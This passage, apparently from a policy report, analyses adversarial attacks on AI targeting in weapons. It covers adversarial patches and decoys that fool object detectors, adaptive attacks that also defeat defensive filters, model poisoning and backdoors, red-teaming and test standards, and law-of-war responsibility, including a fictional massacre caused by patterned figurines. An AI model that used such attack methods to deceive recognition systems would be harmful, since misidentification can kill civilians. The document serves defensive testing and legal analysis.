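Zhang and colleagues warn against relying on a simple majority vote, citing a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software reclassified her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

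The crash is weak evidence about voting, since RAND thinks the car relied on individual sensors and did not combine them. It does show that several sensors can perform poorly on the same unusual object at once. RAND recommends keeping one continuous track for each object even when its label changes. This would also help if an opponent made the system's label for a vehicle switch repeatedly between "lorry" and "bus".

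### Training on attacks and filtering the picture

In adversarial training, a common defence, developers compute patterns that defeat the model, add pictures containing these patterns to its training data with the correct labels, and train it again. Filtering finds areas of a picture that look like a computed pattern and blurs or covers them before the model receives the picture.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, mostly filters, using 94,000 pictures with patterns added to fool detectors. Without a defence, the average precision of 11 detectors in finding people was 31 per cent. The three best filters raised it to about 76 per cent. However, these patterns targeted only the detectors. Many of the filters failed against adaptive attacks, in which the opponent knows the defence and computes a pattern to defeat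 the filter as well. For instance, a filter that looks for abrupt colour changes can miss a smoother pattern.

One of the three best filters, PAD, held up well against adaptive attacks, but it took about 30 seconds per picture. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres in that time. PAD also did worse than many other filters on photographs of printed patterns, because it sometimes mistook people for patterns and removed them from the picture. An opponent who learned what triggers such a filter might be able to use it to hide.

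Natural-looking patterns, such as a picture of a dog, got past most filters but hid people less well. Without a defence, the detector's precision was 71 to 73 per cent against two kinds of natural-looking pattern and 34 to 44 per cent against three more conspicuous kinds. An opponent who designs a pattern to pass the filter may therefore have to accept weaker concealment.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a new filter. The filter separates a picture into coarse and fine detail and blurs areas with unusually strong contrast at any scale. An opponent can evade the filter with a fainter pattern, but adversarial training prepares the model for faint patterns. The table gives average precision for one detector when the attacker knows the whole defence.

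| Defence | No attack | Square patch | Patch on a T-shirt | Patterned clothes | Camouflage-coloured clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 96% | 55% | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| With NAPGuard, the best earlier filter on average | 96% | 82% | 37% | 28% | 41% |
| With the new filter | 96% | 88% | 62% | 70% | 55% |

The combination is a clear improvement and doesn't reduce precision on these unaltered pictures, but it lowered a stricter score on a general photograph collection from 0.374 to 0.349. It also runs the detector on four versions of every picture, which a small drone's computer may not be able to do in time.

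The new defence was weakest against camouflage-coloured clothes, the closest of the four to military use. With a different detector, precision against them was only 32 per cent. All these tests took place on screen and involved people, so they don't show how well a hardened model would find vehicles from the air. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tried eight defences, including adversarial training, against their two-band clothing, which still succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time.

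### What a human reviewer can catch

A person can easily recognise a lorry painted with zebra stripes, as Humphreys pointed out to RFE/RL. A garish patch on a car roof may even help a reviewer, because it suggests that someone is trying to hide the car. But in RAND's imagined search, people check only the pictures in which the software detected something, so they can't find a lorry it missed unless they also look at some of the pictures it rejected.

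Some computed changes to an image are too faint for a person to notice. This matters little if the reviewer sees the picture, because a bus mislabelled as a tank still looks like a bus, but it matters much more if the reviewer sees only a tank symbol on a map.

Good decoys are a harder problem because they also imitate the features that people look for. A pilot watching on video attacked even the crude mock F-16.

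Reviewers also need time to check each alert. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, one person can make 240 checks an hour. If an opponent's decoys raise the number of alerts to 480 an hour, that person must skip half of them or rush them all. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect that enough false alarms could force the deployer to ignore the system altogether.

People may also trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all alerts without looking, and checks the rest carefully enough to reject 90 per cent of the wrong targets among them. The reviewer then stops only 45 per cent of wrong attacks. A system that is usually right encourages this habit, so a reviewer may be least careful when an opponent first uses a new deception. The Uber car in Tempe had a safety driver, but US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

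Reviewers can also overrule a machine correctly. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that satellite warnings of an American missile attack were false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered them. Petrov's reasoning drew on more than the satellite data, because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only a handful of missiles. A reviewer who sees only the software's output has no such basis for disagreeing with it.

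A deployer can keep reviewers alert by testing them. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check, and a deployer could insert known decoys into a reviewer's queue.

### What human control has to mean

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue that adversarial attacks affect what human control of weapons must involve. Many governments agree that weapons should be under "meaningful human control", but they have not settled what that requires. Researchers have made models label a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle by slightly altering the pictures. A human operator would not make these mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues believe that these weaknesses are inherent in current deep learning, so developers can't simply repair them. Even if autonomous weapons eventually made fewer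 mistakes than soldiers on average, they could still fail disastrously in unfamiliar conditions, so a person should remain involved as a "fail-safe".

They add that this person must understand what the machine is doing, and that an opponent can attack this understanding too. In one experiment, software still labelled a slightly altered picture of a lorry correctly, but its explanation pointed to the cloudy sky behind the lorry. Software that only advises a human commander is also vulnerable. A weapon that is predictable in ordinary conditions may become unpredictable when attacked. This matters because the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand and predict.

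Human review is a strong fail-safe against errors peculiar to machines but a weak one against good decoys. The reviewer doesn't have to be better than the weapon at every task, but does have to make different mistakes. Suppose a computed pattern makes the weapon take a bus for a tank 20 per cent of the time, and a reviewer overlooks 5 per cent of those errors. Only 1 per cent of such buses would then pass both checks. Decoys are harder to catch because they can deceive people too. Human analysts and pilots have fallen for dummy tanks, false radio traffic and inflatable bridges, so keeping a person involved does not guarantee a correct decision. A good dummy tank might fool the weapon 60 per cent of the time and the reviewer in 70 per cent of those cases, so 42 per cent of the dummies would pass both checks.

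Machines with the same software can also fail together. A pattern that defeats one drone may defeat a hundred drones running the same model. Pilots would probably vary more in what they noticed, though they can still share a mistake if they have all received the same false intelligence.

Amoroso and colleagues overstate the case in places. Researchers got the bus classified as an ostrich by altering a digital picture, which an opponent can't do to a real bus on a road. The 2026 results also show that adversarial training and filtering can recover much but not all of the lost precision. Human review during an attack requires a working link, which the opponent may jam. Their argument best supports giving reviewers the picture itself, enough time, and information from outside the system, because a person's approval adds little protection without these.

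### Noticing, fixing and fielding

An opponent will eventually find a countermeasure that works, so the deployer also has to respond quickly. Zhang and colleagues draw this lesson from electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side had to recognise that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a replacement. They describe a similar cycle for AI and estimate its timescales.

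| Step | What the deployer does | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Detects that something is defeating the AI | Highly variable |
| Fix | Develops new software or tactics | Days to weeks |
| Field | Installs the software and trains personnel | Hours for software, weeks for training |

Noticing that a countermeasure has worked is the least certain step, because a missed target leaves no obvious evidence. A drone that fails to recognise a disguised lorry reports the same thing as a drone over an empty road. An attack on a decoy is easier to discover because someone may see the wreckage or the video. RAND notes that decoys can also give the AI's deployer pictures for retraining.

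Spot checks can find targets the software missed, but luck plays a large part. Suppose the software rejects 10,000 pictures a day, 20 of which contain a disguised lorry, and a person checks 200 at random. Even if the checker recognises every lorry in the sample, the chance of finding at least one that day is about 33 per cent. At this rate, it would take eight days to reach a 95 per cent chance.

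The deployer can also watch for a fall in detections. If drones normally find ten lorries a day and a new pattern hides three of them, one day with seven detections proves little, since chance would produce seven or fewer about one day in five. Ten such days would be very unlikely by chance, but the opponent might have sent fewer lorries. A second sensor can give an earlier warning, for instance when a thermal camera keeps detecting hot engines where the daylight camera finds no vehicles. A drone that flies without a link can deliver this warning only if it returns.

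Noticing a countermeasure can take longer than developing and installing a fix. If a deployer takes 30 days to notice a pattern, 10 to develop a fix and 1 to install it, the pattern works for 41 days. Halving the time to notice would shorten that by 15 days, while halving the development time would shorten it by 5.

Russia's striped lorries were unusually easy to notice, because pictures of them appeared online. Ukraine also has plenty of ordinary training data. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes who said that developers had trained the Hornet drone on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Most of that footage presumably shows vehicles without stripes, so retraining would still require pictures of striped ones. Developers could save time by digitally adding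 stripes to existing pictures, though the result might not match real paint in sunlight.

Brave1 has not said how long an update takes, so RAND's estimate of days to weeks cannot be checked against a measured Ukrainian figure.

To install an update within hours, crews also need to be able to reach the drones and connect them to a computer. Drones already packed in crates near the front may keep the old model. The opponent can repaint a lorry in an afternoon, but the deployer has to test the new model for new mistakes and may need another legal review.

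Retraining a filter on known patterns may not protect against new ones. Zheng and colleagues retrained several filters on their large collection and tested them on a kind of pattern that was not in the training set. With one filter, the detector's precision rose from 4 to 71 per cent, but with another it rose only from 18 to 22 per cent.

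## Testing a system against an opponent who adapts

Tests of whole weapons have the same limitation as retrained filters, because testers can only try countermeasures that someone has thought of. US policy nevertheless calls for tests against an opponent who keeps changing tactics.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure covers the effects of jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a weapon that attacks a dummy tank has failed even if its software ran exactly as written. The definition also covers enemy infiltration of the supply chain, which is one way to plant a backdoor.

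The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive required the same measures to "ensure" that weapons worked against "adaptive adversaries", and that sentence didn't mention countermeasures. The 2023 version requires sufficient confidence instead. This wording is more accurate, because no set of tests can ensure success against an opponent who is free to try something new, but it is harder to enforce, because the directive doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient. The change of verb may mean little, since Lawfare describes the 2023 update as mainly an attempt to make the policy clearer, and the directive's section on testing still opens with the words "to ensure".

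The added phrase about countermeasures requires testers to consider what the opponent might do, but it lets them leave out anything they judge impracticable. Few testers would probably have listed tyres on a bomber's wings as a countermeasure before Russia put them there.

The directive calls for a standard of testing that matches the harm an unintended engagement could do, but it sets no maximum failure rate. It makes a senior official responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not meet that standard.

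Apart from some defensive and non-lethal types, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. If the Pentagon comes to expect countermeasures so different that the weapon falls outside its original approval, the officials have to review it again. A drone with target lock skips this review because it is semi-autonomous, but it still has to be tested. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases. The waiver doesn't cover testing, which remains compulsory even when the three officials no longer have to check the results.

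### The overdue revision and other rules

The 90-day deadline for a new version of the directive passed around 3 September 2026. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described the update as pending in late July, and no news report of a new version had appeared by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version.

A revision of the 2023 directive could change what testers have to prove. The directive requires them to show that a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements". The White House memorandum that ordered the revision defines robustness more broadly, to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. If the new directive adopted that definition, testers of a drone designed to find plain green lorries in clear weather might also have to show that it can cope with smoke and with lorries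 painted in stripes.

The memorandum's main purpose, however, is to speed up adoption. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, asked the Pentagon in a letter how it was balancing speed against the risk of enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. His office also warned against a revision that shortened testing. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to put reliability first.

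Congress may also write the test standard into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". The passage it quotes doesn't include the 2023 phrase about countermeasures.

A Pentagon manual of December 2024 sets more detailed rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing means trying the complete weapon with ordinary crews in conditions like those of combat, which can reveal mistakes that a test of the recognition model alone would miss. The Pentagon added a guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025, but it is only advisory, whereas programme staff have to follow the manual.

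Britain's rules put more weight on repeated testing. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires AI systems to perform within acceptable limits and staff to keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system enters a new context. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns the policy's principles into duties for project teams. On a sensible reading, a new type of enemy decoy is a new context, so it would call for fresh tests even if nobody had changed the software. The US directive similarly calls for monitoring to identify when changes in the operational environment require more testing.

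### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose testers send a munition towards a dummy tank 60 times, varying the place and the light, and it never attacks. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. The calculation that gave an upper bound for the decals on toy vehicles works here too. After n clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

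Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 60 clean trials the bound is 3/60, or 5 per cent. If the deployer sent 1,000 of these munitions towards similar dummies, about 50 could attack the dummies and still be consistent with the test result.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
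| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testers need 59 trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 5 per cent, or 93 trials if the system fails in one of them.

The trials have to be independent, so 60 passes over one dummy on the same morning would provide little more evidence than a few. Each trial also has to give the weapon a chance to make the mistake being tested. Flights over real tanks show how many the weapon misses, but not whether it would attack a bus.

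Three hundred trials may be affordable for a $6,000 drone, particularly if testers remove the warhead and reuse the drone. They would be too expensive for a million-dollar missile that can fly only once. A simulation can run thousands of trials cheaply, but the bound then applies only to the simulation, and, as with computed patterns, a printed marking can be very different from the same marking on screen. Testers can check a simulation by repeating some of its cases outdoors. If the results disagree, running more simulated trials will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

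### How an opponent changes the odds

The 3/n rule works well for a risk such as engine failure, because nobody chooses the conditions in which engines fail. It works less well in battle, where the opponent chooses many of the conditions.

Suppose the 60 clean trials covered six kinds of decoy, with ten trials each. The bound of 5 per cent then applies only to an opponent who uses all six equally often. If the opponent uses just one kind, only ten of the trials are relevant, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent for every kind would take 354 clean trials.

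Tests put no upper limit on how often a system will fail against a countermeasure that nobody tried. Suppose a munition fails in 2 per cent of attacks against familiar countermeasures but in 60 per cent against one that the testers overlooked. If the opponent happens to use the overlooked one in 5 per cent of engagements, the munition fails about 5 per cent of the time. Once the opponent notices that this countermeasure works and uses it in 90 per cent of engagements, the failure rate rises to about 54 per cent, although the weapon has not changed.

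An opponent can also adapt without deceiving any sensor. In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, since the operator selected the group while it was together. A test in which the tanks stay in formation would not show which vehicles the drones attack after the group breaks up.

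### Red teams

A red team is a group of people who play the opponent and search for new countermeasures. Ordinary trials, by contrast, measure how often a known countermeasure works.

The test's organisers first decide how much the red team may know. They might give it only what an enemy could see from outside, or a complete copy of the recognition model, as if the enemy had captured a munition. The red team tries a countermeasure, studies the result, changes its approach and tries again. The weapon's crew should not know in advance which countermeasures the red team will try.

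When the red team finds something that seems to work, testers need to repeat it in fresh trials to measure how often it works, because the first result may have been luck. Suppose a red team tries 40 useless markings, and the munition misses a marked vehicle 10 per cent of the time whatever the marking. With five trials for each marking, there is a 29 per cent chance that the munition will miss three or more times with at least one of them.

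The 3/n rule doesn't apply to the red team's search, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy would do. If 60 different ideas fail, the test shows only that the team did not find a weakness with the time and knowledge it had. A failed search by a team with two days and no access to the model is much less reassuring than one by a team with three months and a complete copy.

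Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 published defences for machine learning models. The developers had tried to test them against attackers who knew the defence, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 by tailoring attacks to each one. The experiments used digital inputs, so they don't show how easily an opponent could do the same to a drone, but they suggest that developers should not be the only people who test their defences.

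### GARD, SABER and countermeasure ranges

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences and better ways of testing them. One product is Armory, software that runs the same attacks against different defences so that researchers can compare the results. Another is APRICOT, a public collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in everyday places.

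*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of photographs of patterns designed to cause false positives. The researchers found it very hard to keep the patterns effective under varying light, distances and angles. Some still worked, including a few against models not used to create them. Software could often flag the patterns as unusual parts of the picture. The results are useful for designing tests, but they come from ordinary photographs and general-purpose detectors, so they are weak evidence of a particular weapon's error rate.

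A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to test military equipment. DARPA wants a red team that can assess AI-enabled ground and air vehicles by combining physical deception, adversarial patterns, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. This is closer to what a real opponent might do, since an enemy can jam a drone's link and disguise its target at the same time. At launch, DARPA set out the programme's aims and methods but had no measured success rates to report. SABER is therefore evidence that the Pentagon recognises the gap in its testing, but it does not yet show how well the Pentagon's weapons resist attack.

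Countermeasure ranges provide physical threats that a software team can't reproduce. The Pentagon's Center for Countermeasures tests weapons and sensors against such threats, including a laser threat to a driverless vehicle's sensors. A useful test would send the vehicle along the same route with the laser off and with it on at several angles and brightness levels. Testers would record the distance at which the vehicle lost its view of the road, what it did next, and whether it reported a fault. A vehicle that stops and reports a blinded camera is much safer than one that keeps driving.

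The White House memorandum also called for an AI test range for national security, if money is available, and for standard test methods within 120 days. Standard methods would make drones easier to compare. But an opponent who learned the standard set of countermeasures would know which ones to avoid, so testers would need to keep some secret and change them regularly.

### Fewer independent testers

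The Pentagon's operational test office oversees the testing of major weapons independently of the armed services that buy them. In May 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). The next year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would give it more work.

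The armed services carry out most tests themselves, so testing continues despite these cuts. But there are fewer independent people to question whether a service chose realistic countermeasures, a choice the directive leaves largely to judgement.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. A deployer that doesn't monitor a system is unlikely to learn that an opponent has found a weakness in it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The Pentagon's responsible AI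 division, which advises project teams and is separate from the test office, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

The Pentagon is also changing how it chooses autonomous weapons. Its Project Agincourt, which began in September 2026, is meant to connect robotics companies directly with military units. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the project's leaders, who say that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems are expanded. The letter gives no date for operational testing to start.

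Combat is the most realistic test available, and a weapon that performs well in a competition may still fail in combat. But a military that relies on combat results will face some countermeasures for the first time with live weapons. The results can also be misleading, because missed targets leave little evidence.

According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. Troops could then get improvements quickly, but the people judging a weapon would also be responsible for deploying it. An independent test office avoids that conflict of interest if it has enough staff to examine the results.

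### What a commander needs from a test report

The directive requires US commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing. To do that, a commander has to know what the tests covered. An overall accuracy of 90 per cent is little help, because it could combine an excellent result on uncovered tanks with a terrible one on tanks under nets.

The report should list each countermeasure separately and distinguish missed targets from attacks on the wrong object. The table shows part of such a report for a hypothetical munition. Half the trials included a real tank, and the other half had only dummies or civilian vehicles.

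| Condition | Tanks missed | Wrong objects attacked | Wrong-attack rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 3 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 5% |
| Camouflage nets | 21 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 5% |
| Heated dummy tanks | 4 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 30% |
| False satellite signals | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14% |
| Nets and heated dummies together | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

A commander could reasonably use this munition against an opponent who relies on nets, while accepting that it would miss about a third of the tanks. Heated dummies are a much greater problem near civilian vehicles, because software that mistakes a warm dummy for a tank might also mistake a warm lorry for one. The clean result with false satellite signals is less reassuring than the clean result with nets, because it comes from a third as many trials.

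The commander can't work out the combined effect in the last row by multiplying the separate results, because one countermeasure may change how well the other works. Leaving that row out of the report would make the testing look more complete than it was.

Some gaps in testing may be hard to notice, so the test report should give the software version, the height and angle of the cameras, the season, the light and the kinds of civilian vehicle present. If every trial took place in summer, the commander should treat snow as untested. The report should also state how much time the red team had, how much it knew, and whether anyone tested the weapon against an opponent with a captured copy.

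Finally, the commander needs to know how to recognize a failure in use. Possible signs include a fall in detections, a rise in the number of targets, a disagreement between cameras, and a satellite position that doesn't match the view of the ground. Testers can record how often each sign appeared during successful and unsuccessful trials, so that crews know which warnings to trust.

The report can also include the number of errors that should cast doubt on its figures. If the true rate of wrong attacks were 5 per cent, four or more wrong attacks in the first 20 would happen less than 2 per cent of the time, so that many would be good evidence that conditions had changed or that the test had missed something. Near civilians, a commander would need to stop much sooner, perhaps after one wrong attack or a near miss. The Senate draft would help by requiring weapons to record how they selected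 targets and by creating a central record of failures and near misses, so that one unit's warning could reach others using the same software.

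## Who is responsible when a deceived weapon hits the wrong target

Records of how a weapon chose its target also matter after it has hit civilians, because the deployer may blame the opponent for tricking the weapon, while the opponent may blame the deployer for firing it. The law of war has long-standing rules on attacks and on deception, but lawyers disagree about how those rules apply when an opponent deceives a machine.

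### The rules on attack and deception

Most of the rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly applies to wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but it accepts many of the same duties as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

| Rule | What it requires | Articles |
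|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, and not at civilians | 48, 51(2), 52 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Do not strike military targets and civilians without distinguishing between them | 51(4) |
| Proportionality | Call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | 51(5)(b), 57(2) |
| Precautions in attack | Check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and stop if the target turns out to be wrong | 57(2) |
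| Constant care | Take care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks | 57(1) |
| Precautions in defence | Protect civilians under one's own control from the dangers of the fighting, as far as feasible | 58 |

Article 49(1) defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so a sentry gun guarding a base is attacking when it fires. The side using the gun is therefore bound by proportionality and the detailed precautions in Article 57(2), which apply only to the side carrying out an attack.

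Article 37 separates lawful ruses from perfidy. A ruse misleads the enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war, as camouflage, decoys and false radio traffic usually do. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming a status that the law protects, such as that of a civilian or a wounded soldier. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots enemy troops commits perfidy. The law forbids this because troops who fall for it once may shoot the next person who really surrenders.

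Lawyers also disagree about whether a human has to apply these rules. Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not say that a person must perform it, so a machine that did it equally well would comply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people who plan and carry out attacks must make these judgements. Deception is no less of a problem under Jensen's view, because if software checks the target, a pattern that makes a bus look like a tank defeats the legal check as well as the recognition model.

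### The deployer starts out as the attacker

According to Kwik, most countermeasures are lawful ruses, and a bomb that the enemy misdirects is still an attack by the side that dropped it. By the same reasoning, if a decoy leads a munition to destroy a barn, the deployer has attacked the barn. Deployers must allow for the opponent's foreseeable actions, and one that releases weapons whose AI has been badly poisoned could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

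Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so a deployer that tested its weapon properly and watched it closely may have acted lawfully even if it killed the wrong people. But the deployer can hardly call a countermeasure unforeseeable if its own red team had found it or the enemy's army newspaper had recommended it.

The opponent must also take constant care and follow the basic rule of distinction, even when its deception is only a ruse. It therefore may not use a pattern that will obviously make the weapon fire into a crowded street. If the opponent breaks these rules, Article 51(8) expressly requires the deployer to still meet its own obligations, and lawyers apply the same principle when one side uses civilians as human shields.

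### Three tests for moving responsibility to the opponent

An opponent who hacks into an armed drone and fires its missile at a bus is plainly the attacker. An opponent who deceives the drone with a pattern on a bag has much less control, and lawyers have proposed different tests of responsibility for such cases.

Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that experts published in 2020, anyone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. As Kwik summarises the commentary, an opponent that only partly interferes with a weapon is also responsible if it knowingly directs it at targets of its choice, or if it intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the opponent foresees indiscriminate attacks but does not intend them, it may breach its duties under Articles 57(1)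 and 58(c), but the deployer remains the attacker. The rule concerns hacking, so it covers a printed pattern only by analogy.

William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, distinguishes taking over a weapon from parrying it. A parry turns the weapon away from its intended target without choosing a new one, and the side that fired remains the attacker. If the British fleet's chaff did help send missiles towards the Atlantic Conveyor in 1982, it was a parry in this sense. Boothby restated this view in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. He writes that there is a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of a missile and uses it to cause harm, but that mere deflection is difficult to describe as an attack. He expects many cases between the two to be hard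 to classify.

Under Kwik's test, using a countermeasure is itself an attack if the opponent could foresee violent harm from it. The opponent must then judge proportionality and take precautions, just as it would before firing a gun. Kwik reasons that even a careful deployer of the weapon may be unable to detect a computed pattern before the weapon reacts to it, which would leave civilians unprotected if the opponent had no duty to protect them.

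The timing of the countermeasure affects what the opponent can foresee. Suppose the opponent poisons a model so that a weapon fires too readily, but the deployer will not use the weapon until next month, at a place it has yet to choose. Kwik thinks the harm is too remote for the poisoning to count as an attack, and that the deployer has time to inspect its software. A backdoor is much more likely to count as an attack, because the opponent decides when and where to trigger it.

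### One market, three versions

Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also for the Lieber Institute, opens with a fictional massacre. AI-powered sentry guns in an occupied town, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier, shoot dozens of people coming home from the Friday market. All the victims are carrying turtle figurines from a market stall. The opponent made the figurines and covered them with a pattern that the guns' software classifies as a rifle.

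In this version, the opponent intends to kill the civilians, and it is the attacker under all three tests. It does more than deflect an attack, because it chooses whom the guns will shoot. Kwik concludes that the opponent violated Article 51(2) and that those responsible might be guilty of a war crime under Article 85(3)(a).

Now suppose the opponent leaves hundreds of patterned bags around the town at night, hoping the guns will waste ammunition on them while its soldiers slip past. It doesn't want to hurt anyone, but it knows that people will pick up some of the bags and take them to the market.

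In a third version, the opponent puts the pattern on its own soldiers' jackets to hide them from the guns. A trader later sells some captured jackets at the market, and in the evening light the software misidentifies a folded jacket as a rifle. The opponent had no reason to expect this error.

The table shows who would count as the attacker.

| Test | Opponent wants the market-goers shot | Opponent foresees it but has another aim | Opponent could not foresee it |
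|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo Manual, as Kwik reads it | Opponent | Deployer | Deployer |
| Boothby's parry | Opponent | Probably the deployer | Deployer |
| Kwik's foreseeable harm | Opponent | Opponent | Deployer |

The tests give different answers about the bags. Suppose the opponent wants to get three soldiers past the guns and expects five market-goers to die. If the opponent counts as the attacker, it has to weigh those deaths against the advantage and give up the plan if they would be excessive. It also has to reduce the danger where it can, for instance by leaving the bags the night before a day with no market.

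If the deployer is the attacker, the opponent's duties are much vaguer. Article 58(c), one of the Oslo Manual's two fallback provisions, protects only civilians under a party's own control, and here the deployer controls the town. The opponent's remaining duties are constant care and the basic rule of distinction. These would probably forbid a plan certain to cause a massacre, but it is less clear whether they forbid one likely to kill a few people.

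Boothby's answer is only probable because it depends on how one describes the opponent's choice. The opponent did not choose particular victims, but it ensured that the guns would fire at anyone carrying a bag. If that counts as choosing a category of targets, using the bags is no longer a parry, and the Oslo Manual's rule on knowingly directing a weapon might also apply.

In the jackets case, the deployer is the attacker under every test, but it may not have broken any rule with the first shots, which took its crew by surprise. The civilians they killed would then have died without anyone acting unlawfully. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to stop when it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so the deployer would break the law if its crew realised that the guns were shooting shoppers and let them continue.

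### Objections to judging by state of mind

All three tests depend to some extent on what the opponent wanted or knew, and outsiders can rarely find that out. Boothby and Kwik both concede this. Kwik argues that investigators can infer intent from the technology. A backdoor that makes a gun fire at people carrying a particular bag, for example, gives the opponent so much control over the result that it almost certainly wanted that result.

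The inference is weaker for a pattern that only makes a weapon less accurate, since the opponent could have had several aims. The deployer usually holds the weapon and its records, so it is often the only party able to work out what happened. It also has an interest in blaming the opponent. Kwik accepts that evidence may be secret or missing, and says the test is mainly for soldiers who want to know their duties before they act. The test works better for that purpose than for settling blame afterwards.

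A test based only on results would avoid the problem of proof, but it would also make the opponent responsible for the jackets. A foreseeability test can reduce the problem of proof if it is based on what a reasonable commander would have expected. If it were based on what the opponent actually knew, the opponent could escape its duties by never asking where the market was.

In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, Corn, a former US Army lawyer, considers software that generates false radar, heat and radio signals to mislead an enemy's machines. The enemy might then shell a village where it wrongly believes troops are hiding. Corn doubts that corrupting the enemy's decision amounts to controlling its weapons. Treating them as the same could relieve the side that fired of its own duty to take precautions.

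Kwik tries to prevent this by requiring the deployer to monitor its weapons, intervene and make them resilient, even when the opponent is the attacker. But these duties are weaker than an attacker's, so they don't fully answer Corn's worry. It might be simpler to treat both sides as attackers, one for firing the weapon and the other for redirecting it. Each would then have to consider the civilians, and neither could avoid its duties by saying the other was the attacker.

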